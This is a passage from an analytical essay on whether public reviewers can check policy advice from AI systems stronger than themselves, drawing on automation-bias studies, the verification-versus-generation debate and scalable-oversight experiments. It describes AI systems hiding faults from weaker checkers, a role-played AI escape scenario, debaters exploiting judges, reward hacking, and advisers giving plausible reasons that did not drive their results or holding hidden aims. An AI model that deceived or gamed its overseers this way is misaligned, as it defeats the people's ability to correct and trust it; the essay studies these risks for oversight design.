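The argument so far has treated reviewers' ability as constant, but working with a good adviser may reduce it. In experiments summarised in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) found that people whose AI assistance gave direct answers relied on it more over time than people whose assistance supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article doesn't describe the tasks or give the number of participants, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

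Other experiments are easier to assess. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. One task asked them to advise a fictional company, using a spreadsheet and notes of interviews with its staff. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, because the notes changed the meaning of the figures. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with AI and only 60% of those who had also been briefed on how to use it. The consultants had the evidence and were competent to read it, which is roughly the position of reviewers who check a report's assumptions.

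That experiment measured reliance in a single session. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a lasting loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Looking for growths on a screen is also very different from reading a cost estimate, though both depend on sustained attention to material that is usually fine.

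Asking the adviser to explain its advice may not restore that attention. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided. A short list of assumptions might meet that condition, but a derivation that reviewers have read twice without understanding does not.

Caputo suggests watching for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrule the AI system. Approval speed is a useful sign, but the override rate becomes less useful as advisers improve. An official who reviews 50 recommendations from an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of seeing no wrong ones, and would then be right never to overrule it. A better test would be to plant errors in some reports, as one British department already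 does when it trains its reviewers. But staff can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes beyond the staff's understanding.

### Limits on use

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) sets out the best-developed limits, borrowing from the rules under which the US Congress gives power to agencies. Congress has to supply a principle to guide the agency, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. By analogy, Caputo would delegate to AI for specific and limited purposes, require reasons, and have a person sign off on very large changes. He suggests that people might keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for themselves, or at least supervise them closely. His proposal is about governing AI, so applying the same limits to advice on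 public policy is an inference.

A rule that officials may act only on advice they can explain has some basis in existing law. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US research organisation, points out that agencies must account for their rules, although they are unlikely to know fully how a contractor's model was trained. Its example is SweetREX, a federal tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini. But an official can memorise an explanation that the adviser wrote. Caputo warns that AI systems can give plausible reasons that did not determine the result, and recommends testing the reasons against the system's behaviour. Staff could do this for the heating report by repeating their sensitivity test of take-up on the adviser itself.

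None of these authors proposes that governments prefer reversible trials, but the idea follows from Catalini and colleagues' point about slow feedback. A government could try the heating payment that households must claim on 40,000 of the 4 million poorer households. If only 70% claimed it, 12,000 households would miss out instead of 1.2 million, and repaying their lost £200 each would cost £2.4 million. The trial would measure take-up directly, so reviewers would not need to understand the adviser's model of how information spreads between neighbours. The result might not hold nationally, because newspaper coverage would tell more people about the change. Some policies, such as sanctions, can't be tested on a small scale.

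Capping the stakes is a further step in the argument. A department might decide to act on advice it can't check only when the worst plausible loss is below, say, £10 million. Such a cap protects it much less if the same adviser advises on many decisions. If 200 of them contained the same mistake, the total loss could approach £2 billion even though each decision was within the limit. The department would also need to cap the total possible loss from decisions based on one adviser's advice.

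Spatola would change how people use the advice. He wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect failures after using a system for a long time, and to give officials enough time to question it. In a scrutiny body, reviewers could write down their own estimate of the take-up rate before they see the adviser's.

### Would the same standard bar human experts?

Governments routinely act on advice that no minister or reviewer could have worked out. Ministers do not follow the engineering of a bridge or the statistics of a vaccine trial. Caputo observes that courts and Congress oversee agencies that know far more than they do. If officials had to understand all the reasoning behind advice, they would have to reject advice from most specialists as well as from AI systems.

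The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think somebody else has it. Trying to work everything out for herself would often be less rational, because she would do it badly. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment.

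His argument defeats any rule that reviewers must understand everything they approve, but it does not explain how a person without expertise can tell who deserves to be believed. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) addresses that question. Goldman imagined a novice facing two experts who disagree and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. Some of these apply to an AI adviser better than others do.

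A novice listening to two experts argue may notice, even without following the substance, that one answers every objection promptly and the other avoids them. Answering objections is weak evidence that an AI system is right, because it can do so fluently whether it is right or wrong. Experiments on AI persuasion add to the doubt.

She can also count how many other experts agree. Goldman warned that this count is weak evidence if the others just follow a leader. A thousand copies of one model are an extreme case, and models from different developers may share enough training data to raise the same worry.

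Other specialists can assess an expert's competence, for example by awarding a degree. An audit like the one Caputo proposes would do this for an AI system. But people who pass hard examinations in economics can usually also spot a ridiculous number, while a model may do very well on the examination and fail at a task that looks easier. A qualification is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's, and auditors would have to test something close to the actual work.

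An adviser's interests and biases are another source of evidence. A novice can find out that an expert owns shares in the company he recommends. She can ask who built an AI adviser and what the developer would gain, but the adviser may have acquired aims in training that neither she nor the developer knows about. Seth and Sankarapu's argument applies here, because tests of the adviser's answers can't rule such aims out. Probes might eventually make this evidence better for AI systems than for people, since nobody can inspect a human adviser's brain for signs of deceit.

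Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust the expert. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens on time. A past record may also be good evidence for an AI system, provided its earlier advice was on similar questions and had results somebody could check.

The objection therefore succeeds against a demand for full understanding but is less convincing against limits on use. Much of what makes human experts trustworthy is separate from their arguments. They can lose their licence, and their colleagues would notice if they behaved strangely. Their mistakes also tend to be local, because one incompetent engineer designs only some of a country's bridges, whereas one model might advise every department. A government could require, for both people and AI systems, that something make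 wrong advice more likely to be discovered, though some human consultants would fail that test too.

### The cost of refusing good advice

Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations that nobody can check, and 95 are right. Each right one is worth £20 million to the public and each wrong one costs £100 million. Following them all brings £1.9 billion in benefits and £500 million in losses, so a government that refuses unverifiable advice gives up a net £1.4 billion. At these values, it should follow the adviser unless more than one recommendation in six is wrong, even though its review cannot detect the wrong ones.

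The answer changes if one of the five wrong recommendations costs £2 billion. Total losses are then £2.4 billion, and following every recommendation leaves the public £500 million worse off. A cap would help if officials could tell in advance which recommendations might do that much damage, because they could refuse those and follow the rest. Estimating the worst plausible loss is often easier than judging whether the advice is right, but the adviser could make a mistake about the worst case that officials don't notice.

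Officials would not know the 95% figure either, and their incentives push them towards refusing, because people harmed by a bad policy can complain, while people who would have gained from a good one seldom know that it existed. Delay also withholds the benefits of good policies. Caputo describes a US revision of the limit on fine particles in the air that took three years to change one number, with 700,000 comments to process and a 200-page preamble. Careful review may have improved the rule, but the old limit stayed in force in the meantime.

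A trial of the heating payment would delay the national scheme by at least a winter. If the adviser was right about 90% take-up, the budget would lose nearly all of the £920 million the scheme would have saved that year. Most of that money would go to the 6 million better-off households, which would keep their £200 for another year. The 3.6 million poorer households that would have claimed the new payment would each go without an extra £100.

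## Is policy advice easier to check than to produce?

The less advice reviewers can check, the more good advice a government has to refuse. People who think a weaker checker is enough assume that confirming an answer usually takes less ability than finding it. If that is true of most policy advice, a scrutiny body with modest tools can check the work of a much stronger adviser, but if it is true only of facts and sums, reviewers will be guessing about the claims that matter most. AI safety researchers have argued over the same assumption for years, because some of them hope AI systems will do safety research that people can check.

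### The dispute over verification

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, as he understood it, that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to safety research. Christiano appealed to practical experience and did not argue the point at length.

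John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks the idea comes from a biased selection of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that its mathematical version concerns NP, the class of problems that a checker can settle quickly with a certificate. Checking is easy there by definition, so those problems don't show whether it is easy outside the class. His counterexample is whether a computer program will eventually stop. Anyone can write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

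Readers who replied pointed out that the example works only if the submitter can hand over a program without evidence that it stops. If the checker may return any program that lacks a short proof, submitters will write programs that are easy to prove will stop. One reader suggested a better counterexample, a number with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can make 8,633 by multiplying 89 by 97, but someone who receives only 8,633 has to factor it. That difficulty also disappears if the submitter must hand over the factors. Wentworth is therefore right about answers submitted without supporting evidence, but his argument is much weaker when the checker sets the terms of submission, as a scrutiny body can.

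A stronger argument for his side, about hostile submitters, came up in the discussion. A check has to work on whatever is submitted, and a submitter who wants to deceive will look for a case the checker gets wrong. By this argument, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If a missed mistake carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. An opponent replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. The reply seems right for most policy advice, since a check that catches 60% of errors is well worth having, but it is less reassuring for the rare recommendation that could cost billions.

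The opponent also suggested that people could get round the problem by having AI systems hunt for flaws and judging only the flaws they report. It is hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but easy to confirm one that somebody else has found. Another reader asked how this would ever establish that a program was safe, because there might be another hole after each repair. A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if the searcher is good at finding flaws, so this approach, like re-derivation, needs a system about as strong as the adviser.

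In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth wrote that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, such as a chair or the fridge, he would expect to find faults that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects the work that people delegate to AI systems to be bad in the same way, because people don't know what to look for. Several readers objected that he had changed the claim, since a buyer may miss faults in a chair and still find it far easier to tell whether it is comfortable than to build one. Some also thought he had misstated Christiano's view, and one noted that Christiano finds hiring difficult because it is hard to verify that someone is good at a job.

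The readers' point doesn't help a scrutiny body much, because checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard for the staff available. Wentworth also replied to them that people can generally delegate whatever is easy to check, so the properties that are hard to check become the main obstacle. That argument applies to policy better than his chair example does. In the heating report, the main obstacle is the take-up rate, which is hard to check.

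### Judging research by its results

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more detailed account of when checking works in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). People can judge a piece of work itself or the process that produced it. To evaluate a string theory textbook, a reader could try to follow its claims, or could consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and other physicists' reviews. Most judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because this suspect could hardly have invented such a story. The second reason would not apply to a superintelligent suspect, who could have invented it. Similarly, a thorough and coherent report should reassure a reviewer less when a very capable system wrote it.

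When people judge the work itself, they do best if there is a number to improve, such as a model's error rate. They also do fairly well in the natural sciences, where experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. Economics is harder to judge because economists often can't run controlled experiments. Carlsmith expects the most trouble with what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes philosophy, speculation about the future and some kinds of political debate. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

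He writes about AI safety research, so his categories apply to policy advice only by analogy. A benefit proposal would fall into several of them. Its program either reproduces the predicted saving or doesn't, economists study quantities like its take-up rate, and its trade-off between savings and hardship is a matter for political debate.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar category, "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If ten reviewers are each right more often than not and make unrelated mistakes, a majority of them will usually be right. But if all ten share a weakness for precise-looking figures, adding more reviewers like them won't help. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in fuzzy tasks to go undetected even when the AI system is not trying to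 deceive anyone.

### A question fixed in advance

Mathematicians can check a proof by machine because they agree on the statement before anyone proves it, as they have for the Riemann Hypothesis. Whoever writes the proof therefore doesn't decide what counts as success.

But even in mathematics, how easily a result can be checked depends heavily on whether it comes with a certificate, such as a formal proof. Of the 722 papers by OpenAI's model, 432 came without Lean code, and OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A referee who needed a week for each of the 432 would take more than eight years to read them all.

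The papers with code are weaker evidence about the others than a reader might expect from papers by the same author. Lean would reject a proof of a false statement, so a model that tried to formalise all its results would succeed only with true ones, and its mistakes would be concentrated in the papers without code. A scrutiny body should expect the same pattern from an adviser that supplies certificates for some of its claims, and shouldn't treat them as a sign that the remaining claims are sound.

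### Facts and citations

A scrutiny body can check a cited fact by following a link to the supporting passage, but this confirms only what the source says. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that current methods can check an AI system's claims against documents but not the judgement it used to weigh those documents against each other. Checking claims against documents is still necessary. They cite research in which legal AI tools gave false information in 17% to 34% of queries, even though the tools looked up documents before answering.

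Some claims that look like facts cannot be proved by citing a passage. Suppose the heating report says that no comparable scheme has had take-up below 80%. One comparable scheme with 65% take-up would refute this, but the closest the adviser can come to proving it is a record of its search, listing the databases, the search terms and the reason for rejecting each scheme. A clerk could repeat that search and confirm that it produced the same list, but somebody who knows the benefits system would have to judge whether it was wide enough.

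### Calculations

For a calculation, the certificate is the program and its data, which reviewers can rerun. They will find it harder to establish whether the program calculates the right thing. In the discussion of his 2024 post, Wentworth gives the example of a firm that outsources part of an app. To verify the contractor's code formally, the firm would have to describe exactly what it wants in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the code. In the heating case, reviewers can't say whether the program calculates household income correctly until somebody decides whether a lodger's earnings count towards it.

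Reviewers would probably rely on test cases, which are made-up households whose correct payments they have worked out by hand. Such tests can reject good work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used to compare AI models. A model is credited with solving a problem if its program passes the problem's tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and reported that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

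A reviewer's test could be wrong in the same way. Suppose the law pays households with incomes of up to £20,000, and a test expects no payment at exactly £20,000. A correct program would fail. Anyone could confirm the mistake by comparing the test with the law, but somebody has to suspect the test first. OpenAI's audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because it looked at problems that models often failed, and a lenient test accepts wrong solutions and so makes a problem look solved. Lenient tests are the greater danger for a scrutiny body, because nobody complains when a program passes.

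### Estimates of behaviour

A scrutiny body could confirm a predicted take-up rate of 90% only by counting the claims after the first winter. Carlsmith notes that questions about the future often have a true answer, but that evaluators can't know it when they need it.

Being given an estimate also saves reviewers less work than being given a factor. A reviewer who is told that 89 divides 8,633 can skip the 23 divisions that fail, but one who is told only that the adviser estimated 90% still has to find similar schemes, decide which ones resemble the heating payment and work out a rate. If the adviser hands over its evidence, reviewers can skip the search. The adviser might have gone through thousands of documents to find eight useful schemes, which reviewers could read about in a day or two. But they would still have to judge whether these were the right comparison.

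Liu and colleagues propose that AI systems should write out the judgements they normally leave unstated. Each record would contain a claim, its evidence and the limits within which it applies, so that a person could endorse or reject it and later users could see who had done so. One record for the heating report might say that schemes lose more people when a form replaces an automatic payment than when a form was always required. A former benefits officer could judge that claim without following any statistics, and the scrutiny body could reuse it in its next review. This is a proposal, and an AI system could write down a plausible rule that played no part in its estimate.

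Reviewers can also go wrong when they combine separate estimates. Bowkis and colleagues warn that pieces of research often share assumptions and methods, which makes their errors correlated. The heating report's take-up rate and its forecast of how many households will fall into debt might both depend on the adviser's model of how information spreads between neighbours. If that model is wrong, both estimates are wrong, so their consistency with each other is little evidence that they are right.

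It may be better to ask for advice that doesn't depend on such estimates. In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one reader imagined asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receiving one that exceeded six inches by too little to measure. The sensible response is to ask for a taller pile. Another reader observed that websites often let users write comments in a simple formatting language instead of raw web code, because it is hard to verify that a given piece of code is harmless.

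A scrutiny body could treat the heating report this way. The adviser predicts 90% take-up, only just above the 87.5% that the claimed payment needs, so the reviewers could send the report back and ask for an option that doesn't depend on people claiming. With the automatic payment, the government would give up £120 million a year of the predicted saving for a recommendation that is easier to check.

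The reviewers would then need to know whether the government's records are accurate enough to reach at least 87.5% of the households, which they could measure before the minister decides. If clerks tested 1,000 records chosen at random and found 50 that would not lead to a payment, the true share of faulty records would almost certainly be below 8%, well within the 12.5% allowed. The sample couldn't include poor households missing from the records, so somebody would have to estimate their number separately. Some policies, such as sanctions, have no alternative of this kind because they always depend on how another government responds.

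### Options and weights

Nobody can prove that an option is the best, because nobody can list every possible policy. Rival models or experienced officials can only look for something the adviser missed.

The weights raise a different problem. Wentworth says he couldn't check an AI system's mathematical proof that one fridge was the best for him according to his long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. One reader replied that the obstacle is that nobody has defined "best", not a shortage of computing power, and that choosing a fridge would be easy if someone could write down a formula that scored every one.

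In government, the minister has the authority to supply the formula. Reviewers can then compare a few numbers to confirm that the adviser used the minister's weights. They should also test whether other reasonable weights would change the recommendation, since ministers may not know which weights they prefer until they see the consequences.

The way a minister expresses the weights can also change which claims reviewers need to check. If the minister sets a limit of 500,000 households missing out, the choice between a claimed and an automatic payment depends on the take-up rate. Suppose the minister instead weighs the extra saving from a claimed payment against the loss to poorer households. Leaving administrative costs aside, every household that fails to claim saves the government £300 and goes without £300. This ratio is the same at 90% take-up, where the government saves £120 million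 and 400,000 households miss out, as at 70%, where it saves £360 million and 1.2 million miss out. A minister who thinks £300 matters more to a poor household than to the budget should therefore choose the automatic payment whatever the take-up rate, as long as some households would not claim, and reviewers would not have to judge the adviser's take-up estimate.

### Research papers and security policies

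*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on open-ended research, which has no answer that a program can check. Kirgis and colleagues didn't want to rely on blind peer review, which they considered overstretched and too variable in its results. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS and gave them to AI agents with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

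These graders were well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions. Checking this way takes a lot of work, because somebody has to do the research first. CBO is in a similar position when it has made its own cost estimate, but an examining body usually isn't. The graders might also have undervalued a sound approach because it differed from their own. Two papers are too few to show how much this matters.

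One likely reason engineering and research differ is that, as Carlsmith notes, developers can train an AI system directly on any result they can score. Systems then improve fastest at work that is easy to check. This helps a scrutiny body if advisers will be furthest ahead of reviewers on calculations, where certificates exist. But where developers have nothing better, they also train systems on people's approval. Carlsmith warns that a system may then learn to produce work that appeals to the evaluators' biases, and on estimates and weights reviewers would have little to correct those biases.

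The evidence closest to policy review concerns organisations' written computer security rules. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) tests a procedure in which an AI model compares an organisation's rules with NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures. For each of 1,007 measures, the model reads the most relevant passages and decides whether the rules cover the measure fully, partly or not at all. If something is missing, the model identifies the gap and recommends a change.

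Two security researchers independently judged every measure for two organisations, then settled their disagreements. The best model achieved F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.82 against their verdicts. Experts also rated part of its other output on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the experts rated | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gaps it named were correct | 4.3 | 4.1 |
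| Whether its recommendations were useful | 3.7 | 3.5 |

Saha and Shukla conclude that finding what is missing appears easier than proposing a change that fits the organisation. A rule might require regular reviews of who has access to a system without saying who carries them out. Anyone who compares the rule with the catalogue can see the gap, but choosing the right person depends on the organisation's structure, legal duties and attitude to risk, which its documents may not describe.

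The study covers only two organisations, and the experts rated only a subset of the output. The 0.6-point gap between correctness and usefulness is weak evidence about which task is harder, because they are different qualities. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones might do better at both tasks. The procedure assesses only the content of the rules, so an organisation could score well and still ignore them.

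Because NIST's catalogue already listed what good rules should cover, the model could find an omission by going through the list. A reviewer of policy advice would have to work out much of what the advice should cover unaided. No such list exists for heating payments, but a scrutiny body could start one for benefit changes from its own past reviews. The list could include whether people have to claim, what happens to those who don't, which records the government already holds and which other schemes use the same income test. For the heating report, checking which records already exist would lead reviewers to the automatic payment even if the adviser had never mentioned it.

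## How reliably do weaker judges check stronger systems?

Reviewers can use a checklist to decide where to look, but scrutiny bodies have no figures on how often reviewers catch a stronger adviser's mistakes. AI safety researchers have tried to measure something similar in the laboratory. They ask people or weaker models to check stronger models on questions whose answers the researchers know, and count how often the checker is right.

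In an encouraging early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. So people can make good use of advice they can't fully trust, at least when the adviser makes mistakes they can notice. Later researchers have asked what happens as the adviser's advantage in capability grows.

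### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two unequal players. The Guard tries to catch the Houdini, and the Houdini tries to get something past the Guard. They had up to 14 language models play both roles in four games, and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the Houdini's rating is g points above the Guard's, the Guard should win this share of their games:

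1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A checker rated 200 points behind its opponent wins 1 / (1 + 3.16), or about 24% of the time. At 400 points behind, it wins 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, and at 800 points behind, about 1%. Each extra 400 points divides the checker's odds of winning by ten.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and each model has a separate rating for each role. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. A model 400 points behind on Chatbot Arena could be much closer in a particular game, or even ahead.

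Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating in the game to depend on its general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, and its rating stays flat, as a toddler's would at chess. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line. If the slope is 0.5, for example, 100 extra points of general ability add 50 points in the game. At a higher level, the rating goes flat again because nobody can play any better, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

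They tested this on a version of Nim, a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. Their ratings followed the predicted curve. The weakest models all did about equally badly, ratings rose with general ability among the middle ones, and they levelled off among the strongest, which had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models strayed from the curve, possibly because people voting on Chatbot Arena reward pleasant replies as well as clever ones.

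The upper plateau matters for reviewers because extra capability gives an adviser no further advantage on a task that has reached it. Comparing a quoted figure with the table it came from is probably such a task, since a clerk can do it perfectly.

In Debate, one of the four games, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a third model judged between them. Engels and colleagues drew 20 questions from each of four collections. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. Two other collections gave similar results, but on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, stronger judges hardly improved. If the TruthfulQA pattern held for policy advice, a scrutiny body would gain by upgrading its judge and lose little when the debaters improved, provided both debaters really tried to win.

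In another game, the Houdini hid a fault in a working program and the Guard had to spot it. Extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, but stronger models gained mainly by producing more faults that worked as intended. Among the faults that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker ones.

### Chains of checkers

A weak checker might check a much stronger system more reliably through a chain of intermediate models. A trusted model first checks one that is slightly stronger. If the stronger model passes, it checks the next, and so on up to the system people want to use. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

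Suppose the final system is 800 points ahead of the first checker in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that a checker has a 400-point lead in the game over a system of equal general ability. The formula then gives these results.

| Steps in the chain | Gap in general ability at each step | Checker's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
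|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are better than one, but with eight the combined small risks outweigh the chain's benefit. Without the 400-point lead, one step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that, with slopes like these, a single step is best when the checker has no lead at equal ability, so a chain helps only in games that already favour the checker.

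They then applied the method to their four games, for a system 400 points of general ability ahead of the first checker. Even with the best number of steps, the checkers would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. They would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer among them, and 10.0% in the game of hidden faults. The figure was 9.4% in a role-played scenario in which an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers add that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it would settle near 50%.

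These estimates are uncertain. The strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so the researchers never observed a 400-point gap. The experiments also used only models available in early 2025. A scrutiny body could set up a similar chain by using last year's approved model to check this year's, but if one model had an unnoticed flaw, every later approval would depend on that model. The calculation treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that an error at one step could affect the next.

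### What the games leave out

Policy review could be easier or harder than these contests suggest. The Houdini always tries to win, whereas an adviser's mistakes are usually honest, and honest mistakes may be easier to find than deliberately hidden ones. But researchers told the models in these games to deceive, and a system that had learned to deceive in training might be better at it.

The games also have fixed rules. A Guard has to judge whatever it receives, but a scrutiny body can demand the code, send the report back or ask for a proposal that is easier to check. In the heating case, the most useful thing reviewers could do was ask about automatic payments, which these games don't allow.

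The scoring also leaves out false alarms. In the game of hidden faults, the Guard wins whenever it flags the Houdini's program and isn't penalised for flagging a sound program, so a Guard that flagged every program would always win. The win rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the Guard can tell faulty programs from sound ones.

### Debates with human and AI judges

Debate experiments avoid this problem because the judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, so guessing is right half the time. The two best-known experiments had different results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models then helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight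 with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried tasks on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Both situations have parallels in policy review. CBO's analysts, who can't see the tax data behind student aid figures, are much like the judges who couldn't read the text. Debaters who quote the data against each other could tell them a lot. Reviewers who have all the documents but can't follow the reasoning are in the other situation, where debate helped less.

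People who judge public policy also start with opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI systems debate or one argue alone (consultancy). They grouped the judges by whether their existing beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. The judges saw only the arguments, not the scientific articles. The researchers found that debate helped. They also tested 184 claims about climate, but only with AI judges.

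In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. They asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate of at most about 600 words, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

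Among people who read a single debate, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 people). Among people who questioned a single AI system arguing for one answer, the share barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs. But with so few people, the margin of error on the 57.6% is about ten points either way, so that accuracy is compatible with guessing.

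Even if the figure is exact, a check this accurate would not help a minister much. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that judges are right 57.6% of the time about both sound and wrong ones. They would pass 42 wrong recommendations and 518 sound ones, and reject the other 382 sound ones. About 7.6% of the advice that passed would be wrong, compared with 10% before the check.

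When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to the more confident, the share of correct decisions rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. At that rate, about 5.6% of the advice that passed would be wrong. Letting people talk to one another after reading the debate did not improve the results further. People who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of participants were that sure. A scrutiny body could ask its reviewers to vote separately and record how sure they are, and do further work when the verdict is unsure.

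Professional reviewers should do better than these participants, who read a few hundred words about an unfamiliar subject. Reviewers have days to work, and they can consult colleagues and look things up. But they may not do much better on the parts of a report they can't follow.

The results for AI judges in the same experiments were less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85.3% of the time without debate and 78.9% of the time after reading the debates, though this fall could be chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate made the model slightly more likely to keep that belief. A scrutiny body that replaced its human judges with a small model such as Gemma could make worse decisions than if the model had never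 read the arguments.

In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered judge was also more likely to abandon a right answer (25.8% of the time) than a wrong one (17.7%). Accuracy fell when the researchers required the copies to reach a consensus. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Developers can also train models by rewarding them for winning debates. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) with the first evidence that models trained this way are less likely to earn their reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring than models given ordinary training with an AI judge. When other researchers trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, the answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

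### One good critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these mixed results. In the experiments, a strong model answered a question and argued for its answer. Sometimes a second copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the question and the answer, then judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

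The researchers measured judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. They also read a selection of transcripts to see how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
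|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
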